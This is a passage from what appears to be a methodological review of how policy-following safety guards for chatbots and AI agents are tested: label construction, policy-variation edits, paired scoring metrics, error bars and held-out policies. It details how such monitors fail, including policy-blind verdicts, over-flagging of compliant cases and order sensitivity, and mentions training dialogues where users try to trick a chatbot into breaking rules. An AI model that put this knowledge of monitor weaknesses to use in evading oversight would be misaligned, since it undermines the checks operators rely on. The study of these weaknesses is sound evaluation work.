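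Computed labels can also differ systematically from direct verdicts, even when the rule is simple. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules for dogs and a forum's rules for comments. Each code prohibited three features, none of which depended on a person's intent. The team collected labels for 2,000 items per code under two conditions. In one, 20 people per item said which features were present without seeing the rule, and the team counted a violation if any feature was. In the other, 20 people per item saw the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it.

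The computed labels contained more violations under all four codes. On average, the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. Telling the first group about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone.

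PolicyShiftBench's labels may not be too strict in the same way, because its annotators are models and its blind reviewers seem to have blocked more than the rules did. But the experiment shows that recording facts and applying a rule can produce different labels from asking people whether the rule was broken.

If the operator wants the guard to reproduce its moderators' decisions, including their leniency in close cases, the moderators should label the test directly. Computed labels are better for testing whether the guard applies the written policy. The recorded facts stay the same when the policy changes, so only a difference in the rules can change a label. A judge who labels directly might call the same skirt "short" under one dress code but not under another, even when the codes have no relevant difference.

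## Changing the policy while the content stays fixed

Once the same item has labels under several policies, test makers can run a policy-variation test, which keeps the content fixed, changes the policy and checks whether the guard gives the correct verdict under each policy. The correct verdict changes after a label-changing edit to the policy but not after a label-preserving one.

### Edits and the responses they should produce

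Suppose a shop's AI agent refunds $150 for a kettle that the manufacturer has recalled, without asking a manager. The shop's policy has three rules:

1. Do not give a customer's address to anyone outside the shop.
2. Do not issue a refund above $100 without a manager's approval.
3. Do not promise a delivery date.

The refund breaks rule 2. The table shows how a guard should respond to different edits, assuming the shop allows anything its policy does not prohibit.

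| Type | Edit | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-changing | Remove the violated rule | Delete rule 2 | Allow |
| Label-changing | Add an exception | Rule 2 now ends "unless the product has been recalled" | Allow |
| Label-changing | Move a threshold | "$100" becomes "$200" | Allow |
| Label-changing | Reverse a permission | Rule 2 becomes "Agents may issue refunds of any size without approval" | Allow |
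| Label-preserving | Reorder the rules | The refund rule moves to the end | Violation |
| Label-preserving | Rename identifiers | Rule 2 becomes rule R7 | Violation, citing R7 |
| Label-preserving | Paraphrase | "Refunds of more than $100 need a manager's approval" | Violation |
| Label-preserving | Add irrelevant rules | Add "Do not give medical advice" | Violation |
| Control | Remove the whole policy | No rules | No rule to break, so a flag comes from the guard's defaults |
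| Control | Substitute an unrelated policy | Rules for a recipe site | Allow |

The four label-changing edits here all loosen the policy, so a guard that hardly ever flags anything would pass them. Reversing them, for example by adding the refund rule to a policy that lacks it, tightens the policy and catches such a guard. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) point out in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* that a model that ignores the policy trivially passes label-preserving edits.

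The unrelated policy is probably the cleaner of the two controls. A prompt with no policy is unlike anything the guard normally receives, and the guard may respond to that difference.

### Removing the violated rule

Li and colleagues tried the removal edit and the no-policy control on three models. Qwen3-4B is a general-purpose language model, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking is a version that writes out its reasoning before answering. DynaGuard-8B is the guard that Hoover's group trained to apply operators' own rules.

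| Model | F1 with the full policy | F1 with no policy | Verdicts that became "safe" without the violated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | Below 6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 55.1% | Below 6% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6% | Below 6% | 36% |

Without a policy, accuracy also fell by 12 to 20 points. The scoring still used the original labels, and a guard can't be expected to enforce a rule it hasn't received, so this drop isn't a fault in the models. The result suggests that the models' default notions of harm rarely produce the labels in this test. It doesn't show that the models use the relevant rule, since a guard might flag more content whenever its prompt contains a list of prohibitions.

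The removal edit tests this more directly because it removes only the violated rule from the prompt. But the meaning of the percentages depends on the denominator. If a guard flags only 20 of 100 violations and still flags the same 20 after the violated rules are removed, its "safe" rate of 80% across all 100 cases looks good, even though it cleared none of the 20 cases it first flagged.

Li's group describes the denominator only as "the unsafe subset". The scores offer some clues about which cases it includes. The F1 scores with the full policy match those on the group's augmented version of DynaBench, where Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 63.05%. If e is the error rate, the share of all cases that a model correctly flags is

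t = F1 × e / (2 × (1 − F1)).

For Qwen3-4B this gives t = 0.269 × 0.3695 / (2 × 0.731), or about 6.8%. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) counts 267 violations among the 543 cases of the original DynaBench test set. The augmentation turns 30% of the violations into safe cases, so violations make up about 34% of the new set if the edited cases replace the originals, or 43% if they are added to them. Either way, Qwen3-4B catches at most a fifth of the violations. If the denominator of the removal score included every violation, Qwen3-4B should score about 80% or higher, but the paper reports 64%.

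DynaGuard-8B's score supports the same conclusion. The model misses roughly half of the violations even with the full policy, so a removal score of 36% over all violations would mean that it flagged more cases without the relevant rule than with it.

Li and colleagues therefore probably counted only the violations that each model had first flagged correctly. This is uncertain because the reported fall in accuracy does not fit the same dataset. If Qwen3-4B had switched to answering "safe" every time, it would have lost only its correct flags, which account for 6.8 points of accuracy, but the paper reports a loss of at least 12 points, so some of the results may come from other data.

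If the restricted reading is right, Qwen3-4B's 64% is based on only about 37 cases and DynaGuard-8B's 36% on about 100. The cases also differ between models, because each model is scored only on those it flagged. It would be fairer to compare the models on the violations they had all flagged.

Li's group concludes from these results that fine-tuning has "eroded" DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. The comparison can't establish this because DynaGuard-8B also has twice as many parameters as Qwen3-4B. Measuring the effect of fine-tuning would require running the same probe on DynaGuard and the exact model it was fine-tuned from. The paper includes a smaller DynaGuard-4B in its main results, but not in the removal probe.

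### Edits that produce a wrong label

Deleting a rule makes an item compliant only if the item breaks no other rule. If the shop's policy also said "Get approval for any action that costs the shop more than $50", the refund would still be a violation without rule 2.

Li and colleagues delete every rule that the dataset lists as violated and change the label to "safe". The new label is correct if the list is complete, but the policies in DynaBench contain 13.8 rules on average and as many as 91, so annotators could easily have missed a second violation. A guard that correctly flags the second violation is marked wrong. If 10% of the edited cases still broke some rule, a perfect guard would score 90%, and a guard that missed those violations could score higher.

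Computed labels avoid this problem. After a condition is deleted, rerunning the program that Song and colleagues use for PolicyShiftBench shows whether any remaining condition still blocks the image.

Other edits can also leave the label unchanged. A $150 refund still violates the policy if the limit rises from $100 to $140, and an exception for recalled products doesn't cover a refund requested because the customer dislikes the color. Test makers need to check that the test item falls between the old and new thresholds or meets the exception.

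An edit meant to preserve the label can also change it. Feng's group notes that a rule against attempting an operation and a rule against completing it can lead to different verdicts on the same failed tool call. Shortening "do not try to delete customer records" to "do not delete customer records" therefore changes the policy.

Careful checking may not catch every such change. Weng's group had an AI model rewrite policies and asked three annotators whether each rewrite preserved six aspects of the meaning, including the rule's force, scope and exceptions. On the first pass, the annotators unanimously accepted 97% of the rewrites meant to be equivalent, and the model regenerated the rest until they passed.

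But one of the paper's examples seems to change the scope of the rule. The original rule forbids sharing "private information without verified authorization", and the paraphrase forbids disclosing "confidential data without confirmed consent". A hospital manager could authorize the transfer of a medical record without the patient's consent, which the original would permit and the paraphrase might not. If the actual rewrites changed the scope in similar ways, some of the verdict changes that Weng and colleagues count as failures were reasonable.

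### How AdaptiveSafety combines the edits

Feng and colleagues built the AdaptiveSafety dataset from records of AI agents at work, which include users' requests, the agents' actions and tool results. It has 10,939 training examples and 1,000 test examples, with policies of 1 to 100 rules. They used it to train and test their own guard, AdaGuard.

The dataset contains three kinds of edit. Structural edits change the order of the rules, their identifiers or the length of the policy, for instance by adding relevant rules that the agent did not break. Policy edits keep the record fixed and change a permission, condition, threshold or exception. Behavioral edits keep the policy fixed and change what happened, such as whether the user had authorization, the agent refused, or a tool call succeeded.

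The behavioral edits are a useful addition to a policy-variation test. A guard could learn to associate certain policy phrases with a "safe" label, and changing the policy alone might not reveal this. If the policy stays the same and only the agent's conduct changes, those phrases no longer help the guard predict the label.

After each edit, the group reassessed the policy and record together to list every violated rule. This is safer than automatically flipping the label, because the record may still violate another rule. The paper does not report how often people checked these assessments, so their accuracy is hard to judge.

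The complete list of violated rules also allows a finer test than a yes-or-no verdict. If an agent broke two rules and the edit deletes one of them, the verdict should still be "violation", but the list should shrink from two rules to one. A guard that still lists the deleted rule has made an error that the yes-or-no verdict doesn't show.

Feng's group keeps related variants in the same split, so no test case has a near-copy in the training data. The test set should therefore contain sets of cases that differ by a single edit. But the researchers score each case separately and report no paired results, so the results don't show whether AdaGuard gets both versions right or only the one that matches its defaults. One figure compares scores across policy lengths, but the researchers warn that its lines join different groups of examples, "not controlled policy changes".

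### Reordering and rewording

The order of a policy's rules shouldn't affect the verdict unless the policy gives some rules priority. Li and colleagues tested this on GuardSet-X, a benchmark in which each case depends on only one rule. They compared accuracy under the original order with average accuracy under changed orders. They also measured consistency, the share of cases in which the verdict stayed the same.

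| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed orders | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy and consistency measure different things. GuardReasoner-3B, a guard that reasons before answering, changed its verdict on about a third of the cases but became more accurate. DynaGuard-8B was more consistent than Qwen3-4B but lost the most accuracy, 7.4 points. Only about 13% of its verdicts changed, so most of those changes were from right to wrong. This fits the suggestion by Li's group that DynaGuard-8B relies partly on where a rule appears in the list.

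The paper also gives standard deviations for consistency, from 31 to 47 points, and presents them as a sign that many verdicts flip arbitrarily. They add no information beyond the averages, because each case counts as either consistent or inconsistent, and the standard deviation of such a yes-or-no quantity is always √(p(1 − p)), where p is its average. For Qwen3-4B, √(0.796 × 0.204) gives the published 40.3 points.

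Running the same prompt twice would have been a more useful addition. Li's group reports elsewhere in the paper that DynaGuard-4B has random sampling built into its code, so its verdicts can vary on an identical prompt. If the 8B version works the same way, some of its apparent sensitivity to order is due to chance.

Weng and colleagues included this control. They tested general-purpose models as judges of agent behavior, running each identical prompt three times at temperature zero, a setting meant to make outputs repeatable. They then subtracted the rate at which verdicts differed between these reruns from the rate at which they differed after a rewrite:

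excess flip rate = flip rate after the rewrite − flip rate between identical reruns.

The correction made a large difference for GPT-5.4-mini. Rewrites that should not matter changed 7–9% of its verdicts, the highest raw rate in some comparisons, but 6.8% of pairs of identical reruns also disagreed. The excess averaged only 1.1% across these rewrites.

Moving an exception to the front of a rule had a clearer effect on three other models. The excess was 6.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 6.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 9.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. In one case, an agent republished copyrighted material from a public-health website, which human annotators labeled safe. DeepSeek-V3.2 also labeled it safe in all three reruns, but labeled it unsafe when the exception came first. Its stated reason was that the agent had not verified its authorization to use the material.

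Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number and a review date, changed 2.5–10.5% of verdicts before any correction for noise. Of the 43 changes across the four models, 35 went from "safe" to "unsafe". Random variation would probably not be so lopsided, so the models may associate official-looking notes with strictness.

The larger GPT-5.6-sol had no excess flips after equivalent rewrites. But a test with one policy is a weak basis for ranking models. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest average excess of the four smaller models under the first base policy and the largest, 6.1%, under a second. Claude Haiku 4.5's average excess fell from 3.6% to 0.5%.

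### Loosening compared with tightening

Weng's group also wrote a strict and a lenient version of its policy. Both cover the same six kinds of misconduct, but the strict version treats any violation as unsafe, while the lenient one requires clear and significant harm. Verdicts differed between the two versions 32% to 71% of the time. Of the 516 differences across five models, 515 were "unsafe" under the strict policy and "safe" under the lenient one, as expected.

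These changes are much larger than the effects of rewording, even though the paper describes the two as having "comparable strength". The models clearly respond to how strict a policy is. It is less certain whether they apply its clauses correctly, because the strict policy also tells the model to answer "unsafe" when in doubt and the lenient one tells it to lean toward "safe". A model could follow that general instruction and ignore the specific clauses.

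The agent records come from ASSEBench, a benchmark with separate human labels under a strict and a lenient standard. On records where the two human labels agree, the four smaller models still changed 30–68% of their verdicts. Not all of these changes are errors, because ASSEBench's standards are not identical to Weng's policies, but a test that checks only the direction of change counts them all as successes.

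Labels for each level of strictness would show which changes in a guard's verdicts are correct. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides such labels in FlexBench, a set of 4,000 prompts and responses sorted into five tiers of severity. The strict standard treats only the benign tier as safe, the moderate standard also allows the low tier, and the loose standard allows the middle tier as well. The F1 score of Qwen3Guard, a guard with a fixed taxonomy, dropped by 19.2% on user prompts between the strict and loose standards.

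This drop is weak evidence of how well guards read a policy. Qwen3Guard and most of the other guards never received the different standards as text. Instead, the group chose a new cutoff on each guard's estimated probability that the content was unsafe. The share of unsafe items also falls from 50% to 25% between the strict and loose standards, which lowers F1 even if a guard's error rates stay the same. A guard that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of safe items has an F1 of 0.90 when half the items are unsafe, but only 0.82 when a quarter are. GPT-5 received written instructions for each standard, and its F1 fell by just over 8% between its best and worst standards, so its error rates may have changed very little.

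In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) separately measured how models respond to looser and stricter policies. They tested two general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on 500 health claims and 500 posts from a hate speech dataset. The models first decided whether to remove or allow each item without any policy, which gives a rough measure of what they consider harmful by default. The researchers then counted how many removed items the models allowed under a permissive policy, and how many allowed items they removed under a restrictive one.

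The most striking result was for Llama on health claims, where the permissive policy reversed 69.4% of the model's removals but the restrictive policy reversed only 10.2% of its permissions.

However, many of the verdicts in these counts should not have changed, because the restrictive health policy still allows claims that mainstream medicine supports. Llama had initially allowed 343 claims, and the published rates imply that about 213 of them were true. Continuing to allow those claims is correct, but Barreto and colleagues count it as resistance to the policy. They also count wrong removals as successes, including Mistral's removal of 63% of the true claims it had first allowed.

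The published rates for each class of content make it possible to recalculate the results using only items whose correct label differs from the model's first verdict:

| Model and content | Loosening, as published | Loosening, recalculated | Tightening, as published | Tightening, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, health claims | 69% | 80% | 10% | 17% |
| Mistral, health claims | 80% | 90% | 67% | 74% |
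| Llama, hate speech | 51% | 69% | 48% | 86% |
| Mistral, hate speech | 73% | 84% | 58% | 93% |

On health claims, tightening remains harder than loosening for both models. On hate speech, loosening is harder, although the recalculated tightening rates are based on only 28 posts for Llama and 14 for Mistral. These results don't support a general rule about which change is harder.

Llama's low figure on health claims may not reflect resistance to the policy either. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not (2026)* divides a safety verdict into two steps, first judging the content's type and severity and then applying the policy to that judgment. If Llama classifies a false health claim as true, it will allow the claim under the restrictive policy even if it applies that policy perfectly. The tightening test makes this more likely because it includes only claims that the model initially allowed.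 Including the mainstream medical view of the claim in each test case would remove most of this problem, since the model would then only have to apply the policy.

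## Scoring whether verdicts change with the policy

A policy-variation test produces several verdicts on each item. Pooling them into one accuracy or F1 score ignores which verdicts are for the same item, and this can hide a guard whose verdicts don't depend on the policy. For example, if half of the labels are violations, a guard that flags everything has 50% accuracy, but its recall of 1 and precision of 0.5 give it an F1 of about 67%.

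Some models have scored much higher on F1 than on accuracy. On the half of PolicyShiftBench whose policies also appear in training data, Song and colleagues measured an accuracy of 50.0% and an F1 of 65.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose vision-language model. On AdaptiveSafety, Feng and colleagues tested Laya-Typed-Decisions, whose software cut off part of the input in every case. It flagged about nine in ten compliant cases, with an accuracy of 52.3% and an F1 of 66.2%. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B had a higher accuracy, 59.0%, but an F1 of only 40.1%.

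*AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which tests guards for AI agents, also reports Youden's J, the share of violations a guard flags minus the share of compliant cases it flags. J is 0% for a guard that flags everything or nothing, and about 5% for Laya-Typed-Decisions.

But a policy-blind guard can have a high pooled J. Suppose ten images each break four of five policies and ten others each break one of five. A guard that flags the first ten under every policy and never flags the others catches 40 of the 50 violations and wrongly flags 10 of the 50 compliant cases. Its J is 60%, and its accuracy and F1 are both 80%.

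### Crediting pairs of verdicts

The solution, which is older than guard models, is to score verdicts on the same item together. *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (2018) pairs each sentence with several sets of images and counts the sentence as solved only if the model judges it correctly for every set. A baseline given only the sentence judged 51% of the individual pairings correctly but solved fewer than 5% of the sentences.

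*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a general method. Experts make small edits to a test example that usually change its correct answer, and a model gets credit only if it answers the original and all the edited versions correctly. A policy-variation test uses the same method but edits the policy instead of the example.

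Song's group adapted the idea in the Policy Shift Score, or PSS. Each test case i has an image xᵢ, a target risk category cᵢ, an active policy in that category, a correct label yᵢ and the guard's verdict ŷᵢ. The calculation has four steps:

1. Put all cases with the same image x and category c into a group G(x, c).
2. List the flip pairs in the group, F(x, c) = {(i, j) : i < j and yᵢ ≠ yⱼ}.
3. Give a pair one point if ŷᵢ = yᵢ and ŷⱼ = yⱼ, and no points otherwise. The group score s(x, c) is the number of points divided by the number of flip pairs.
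4. Average s(x, c) over all groups that have at least one flip pair.

In the anatomical drawing example, the social media and family policies block the drawing, and the medical and creative community policies pass it. If a guard gets every verdict right except under the medical policy, where it blocks the drawing, its accuracy is 75%. The group has four flip pairs, because each blocking policy pairs with each passing one. The guard fails both pairs that include the medical policy, so its group score is 50%.

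A simpler way to calculate the group score is a × b, where a is the share of blocking cases the guard gets right and b is the share of passing cases it gets right. Here, that is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Averaging over groups keeps images with many policies from dominating the result. A group with three blocking and three passing cases has nine flip pairs but counts the same as a group with one pair.

Groups without a flip pair don't count toward the PSS. In the held-out half of PolicyShiftBench, the nudity, privacy and text categories have only one policy each, so an image's label in those categories can't flip. Their 294 cases, out of 1,000, therefore appear to have no effect on the PSS. This would explain why PolicyShiftGuard-7B, the guard that Song's group trained, has a PSS of 70.4% on that half, slightly above its accuracy of 69.9%, even though no single group's score can exceed the accuracy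 within that group. The guard got only 15.3% of the privacy cases right, which lowers its accuracy but apparently not its PSS.

The formula also doesn't require the other six policies in the prompt to stay the same within a pair, so a guard's verdict may change because of one of those policies rather than the one that flips the label.

### What a guard can score without reading the policy

A guard that always gives an item the same verdict is wrong on one side of every flip pair, so its PSS is 0. If its verdicts are random, with equal odds for each case, it has a 50% chance of being right on each side, so its expected PSS is 25%.

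Most noisy guards fall between these points. If a policy-blind guard blocks an item with probability q, independently each time, it gets a flip pair right with probability q(1 − q). The expected score is 9% for an item it blocks 90% of the time, and reaches 25% only for an item it blocks half the time. Turning off random sampling doesn't fully solve this, because the two prompts still differ, and a policy's length or vocabulary may change the verdict even if the guard doesn't use the rule.

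A PSS of 15% could therefore come from noise or from correctly following the policy on some items. Counting reversed pairs, in which the guard passes what it should block and blocks what it should pass, helps to distinguish them. A noisy policy-blind guard is equally likely to get a pair right or reverse it, since both have probability q(1 − q). The share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs is thus 0 on average for such a guard, however noisy it is. In terms of a and b, this difference is

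ab − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − 1,

which is Youden's J calculated within the group. Test makers could publish its average over groups next to the PSS without running any more tests. A guard with 15% correct and 14% reversed pairs is mostly noisy, while one with 15% correct and 1% reversed seems to be responding to the policy.

A high PSS doesn't prove that a guard reads individual rules, because the guard may only be responding to how strict each policy sounds. Gardner and colleagues make a similar point about contrast sets, which can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong but can't confirm that it is right.

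### Results on PolicyShiftBench

Song's group tested 19 models that had not been trained on the benchmark's data. The table lists seven of them, with results averaged over the two halves of the benchmark.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 19.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 61.0% | 2.4% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2% | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| QwenGuard-7B | 47.2% | 39.2% | 9.6% |
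| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 70.6% | 50.6% |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B, an image guard that reasons before answering, scores slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on F1 but more than 42 points lower on PSS. It flags enough images to get a decent F1, but it almost never gives the right verdict under both policies.

Fifteen of the 19 models scored below the 25% expected from coin flips. A guard that consistently applies its default notion of harm scores 0, so a score below 25% doesn't mean a guard is less useful than a coin. QwenGuard-7B's 9.6% is probably noise, because its accuracy is below 50% on balanced labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is harder to judge from its PSS alone, but its accuracy suggests that the policy has some influence on its verdicts.

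Accuracy limits how high or low a paired score can be. Johnson and Marasović (2023) worked out these limits in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* When accuracy α is at least 50%, the share of pairs that a model gets entirely right must lie between 2α − 1 and α. If errors fall at random, the expected share is close to α².

These figures are only a rough guide because PolicyShiftBench weights its groups differently. GuardReasoner-VL-3B's accuracy allows a PSS between about 4% and 52%. Its actual PSS is at the bottom of that range, as expected from a guard that gives the same verdict under both policies. GPT-5.4's PSS of 45.5% is close to the 46% expected if its errors were randomly placed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores well below the 33% expected on the same assumption, which suggests that it often keeps its verdict when the policy changes.

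OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since this test, so the highest scores here probably understate what current models can do. The specialized guards' low scores are more informative about the metric, because they show that F1 indicates little about how well a model reads a policy.

The published scores for one model, Qwen3.5-2B, don't fit the balanced labels. Its accuracy of 66.4% on the first half of the benchmark means 336 errors in 1,000 cases. With that many errors, an F1 of 18.2% would require it to miss about 463 of the 500 violations, which is more than its total number of errors. The scoring may have left out answers that it could not parse.

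Feng's group counts an invalid answer as an error, while Zhang and colleagues exclude refusals from the main score of their SafePyramid benchmark and publish the refusal rate separately. In a paired score, excluding one answer removes every flip pair it belongs to. Counting invalid answers and refusals as errors is probably better for comparing guards, since an operator still has to decide what to do with the content.

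### Requiring the right label under every policy

A stricter score credits an item only if the guard labels it correctly under every policy in the test. For n items and k policies,

all-correct accuracy = (1/n) × the number of items with all k labels right.

A policy-blind guard can't get credit for an item if the policies include a flip pair for it, but it can if the policies only cover different subjects, such as drugs, hate speech and self-harm, because it can apply its default notion to each subject.

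The score can look low even when individual verdicts are fairly accurate. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports 46.3% for the larger guard but omits the number of policies. If errors were independent and equally likely under each of k policies, the accuracy per policy would be 0.463^(1/k), or about 86% for k = 5 and 93% for k = 10.

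Errors are rarely independent, because a guard that misunderstands a post may mislabel it under several policies. With an all-correct accuracy of 46.3%, the average accuracy per policy could be as low as 46.3%, if every failed item fails under all policies. It could be as high as 89% for five policies or 95% for ten, if every failed item fails under only one. Publishing the accuracy for each policy would make it unnecessary to estimate the average.

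The meaning of a 46.3% score also depends on how many test items violate no policy, because a guard that always answers "no violation" gets full credit for each of them. If these items make up 45% of the test, that guard scores 45%, and 46.3% is barely better. If every item violates at least one policy, the same guard scores 0, and 46.3% is a substantial result.

### Matching the set of violated rules

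When a policy is a numbered list of rules, a test can also require the guard to name exactly the rules that the content breaks. This exact-match score shows when a guard flags the right item for the wrong reason. If the shop's agent issues an unapproved refund and the guard cites the rule about customers' addresses, the guard's yes-or-no verdict is right but it has named the wrong rule.

Exact match is just as sensitive to the share of compliant cases. Just over half of the DynaBench cases break no rule, so always answering "no violation" scores 50.8%. Feng and colleagues report 49.9% for Laya, a related model whose input was also cut off, although it found only about 2% of the violated rules. Their own smallest guard, AdaGuard-0.6B, found 66% of them but scored only 44.9% because it flagged many compliant cases.

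Scoring compliant and violating cases separately makes these differences visible. The published precision and recall for AdaptiveSafety, which has 500 cases of each kind, are enough to calculate the separate scores:

| Guard | Exact match, all cases | Compliant cases | Violating cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no violation" | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Laya | 31.8% | 60% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 58% | 47% |
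| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.0% | 79% | 43% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 77.1% | 97% | 57% |

GPT-5.2 scores less than three points higher overall than a guard that does nothing, but it identifies the complete set of broken rules in almost half of the violating cases, more often than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does. Most of AdaGuard-8B's lead over GPT-5.2 comes from compliant cases.

Policy length also affects exact match. Zhang's group tested newer models on SafePyramid, where an average case violates about six rules. Its policies come in three levels: independent rules, rules with exceptions and conditions, and similar structures rewritten around invented concepts. The table's last column is calculated as if errors were independent and equally likely for every rule.

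| Level | Rules per policy | Claude Opus 4.7, exact match | GPT-5.5, exact match | GPT-5.5, implied accuracy per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16.1 | 58.1% | 54.0% | 96.2% |
| Exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 30.4% | 35.3% | 96.4% |
| Invented concepts | 33.0 | 13.7% | 12.9% | 94.0% |

Zhang and colleagues take the drop from the first level to the second as a sign that exceptions and conditions make the task substantially harder. But GPT-5.5's implied accuracy per rule hardly changes, so the longer policies alone could explain its drop. Exceptions may still make the task harder, because the conversation does not violate most of the added rules, and these may be easy to dismiss. The drop at the third level is too large for policy length to explain.

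Exact match gives no credit for finding five of six violated rules, so Zhang's group also uses a more lenient score. This score averages results over four thresholds, two of which allow one missing and one extra rule when a case has six violations. The group also reports an error rate, which is the number of wrong rule decisions divided by the number of rules that either the guard or the answer key lists. For GPT-5.5, this rate rises from 10.3% to 15.3% to 30.8% across the levels.

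### Uncertainty when each item appears several times

PolicyShiftBench has 2,000 test cases but only 265 images. The usual standard error for accuracy assumes that the verdicts are independent, but a guard that misreads an image may judge it wrongly under several policies.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups. The formula adds a term for how scores within a group vary together:

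SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. On one reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage, the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one.

In a policy-variation test, the extra term can also be negative. A policy-blind guard gets one verdict right in every flip pair, so on a test made only of such pairs, its accuracy is 50% whichever items the test includes. The clustered formula correctly gives a margin of error of 0 in this case, while the ordinary formula gives one above 0.

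The simplest way to estimate the uncertainty in the PSS is to resample whole images. Test makers draw 265 images at random from the original 265, allowing repeats, and keep every verdict on each image they draw. They recalculate the score, repeat this thousands of times, and take the range covering the middle 95% of the results. Weng and colleagues used a method of this kind, with 10,000 resamples, for their excess flip rates. Resampling individual flip pairs would be a mistake, because one wrong verdict can spoil several pairs.

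Song's group instead reports how much a model's scores vary when it repeats the same test. For many models this variation rounds to 0.0, so the runs are repeatable, but a different set of images could still give a different score.

Almost all the published PSS values on the held-out half are multiples of 1/186. This suggests that the half has 186 groups, or 93 if groups can earn half credit. A score near 50% would then have a margin of error of about 7 points with 186 groups and 10 points with 93. Gemini 3 Flash leads GPT-5.4 on this half by 7.5 points, 55.9% to 48.4%, so their order is uncertain. Miller recommends calculating the difference between two models on each item and then the standard error of the average difference, which usually gives a narrower margin because models tend to fail on the same items.

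*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against standard intervals based on the normal distribution when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points, and makes the same objection to clustered standard errors. For a single proportion, the Wilson interval works better with small samples. If the removal probe by Li and colleagues used about 37 cases for Qwen3-4B and 100 for DynaGuard-8B, the 95% Wilson intervals are roughly 49–78% and 27–46%. They don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two models.

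All of these intervals treat the policies as fixed. Resampling images estimates how a guard would do on other images under the same 28 policies. The result could be much less certain for policies not in the test.

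## Testing on policies kept out of training

Operators write rules that a guard's developers have never seen, so a guard's score on the policies it trained on may be weak evidence of how it will handle new ones. Many test makers therefore use held-out policies, which are whole policies or single rules that do not appear in the guard's training data.

A policy can be unseen in several ways. Suppose a guard was trained on the shop policy from the refund example, which covers refunds, customers' addresses and delivery dates.

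| What is new in the test | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Refunds of more than $100 need a manager's approval" |
| Combination of known rules | The refund rule next to a rule about discounts that the guard knows from another shop's policy |
| Rule in a known category | "Do not refund opened food" |
| Category | "Do not recommend a medicine" |
| Domain or document format | Thirty pages of prose about which web pages an agent may edit |

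The table is only a rough scale of difficulty, because a simple new rule may be easier to apply than a familiar one with three exceptions.

### Llama Guard on other companies' categories

Inan and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023, using 1,680 prompts with labels based on the categories of OpenAI's moderation service. They measured Llama Guard's performance by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

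| Method | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard, no adaptation | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories in the prompt | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with category descriptions and 2 to 4 examples of each | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.856 |

Inan's group concluded that adapting a guard through its prompt is effective. But putting OpenAI's categories in Llama Guard's prompt raised its score by only 0.010, and the score was already close to that of OpenAI's own service. Both sets of categories cover hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, so for many prompts the new policy differed from the old one only in wording. Some distinctions were new. For example, OpenAI separates hate from hate that calls for violence, and Llama Guard's categories do not. The guard scored lower when it had to flag only the prompts that violated one named category.

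Llama Guard's AUPRC on ToxicChat was 0.626, ahead of OpenAI's service at 0.588 but far below the 0.945 it reached on prompts from its own test set. The size of the drop from 0.945 is hard to interpret because AUPRC also tends to be lower when violations are rarer.

### New rules in DynaBench

Hoover and colleagues went well beyond the usual harm categories in DynaBench, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. Writers drafted about 500 rules by hand from 25 topics, such as discounts and medical anatomy, and a list of 204 industries. They used three language models to expand these to about 5,000 rules, and reviewers removed the ambiguous ones. The team then sampled rules by theme, typically three or four at a time, and had a language model paraphrase them, producing 40,000 training policies.

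Language models also wrote the training dialogues between a user and a company's chatbot. In some, the user tries to trick the chatbot into breaking a rule. GPT-4o labeled each dialogue against one rule at a time, because general-purpose models judge single rules more reliably than long lists. A dialogue counts as a violation if the chatbot breaks any rule. The guard receives the whole policy at once, so its task is harder than GPT-4o's.

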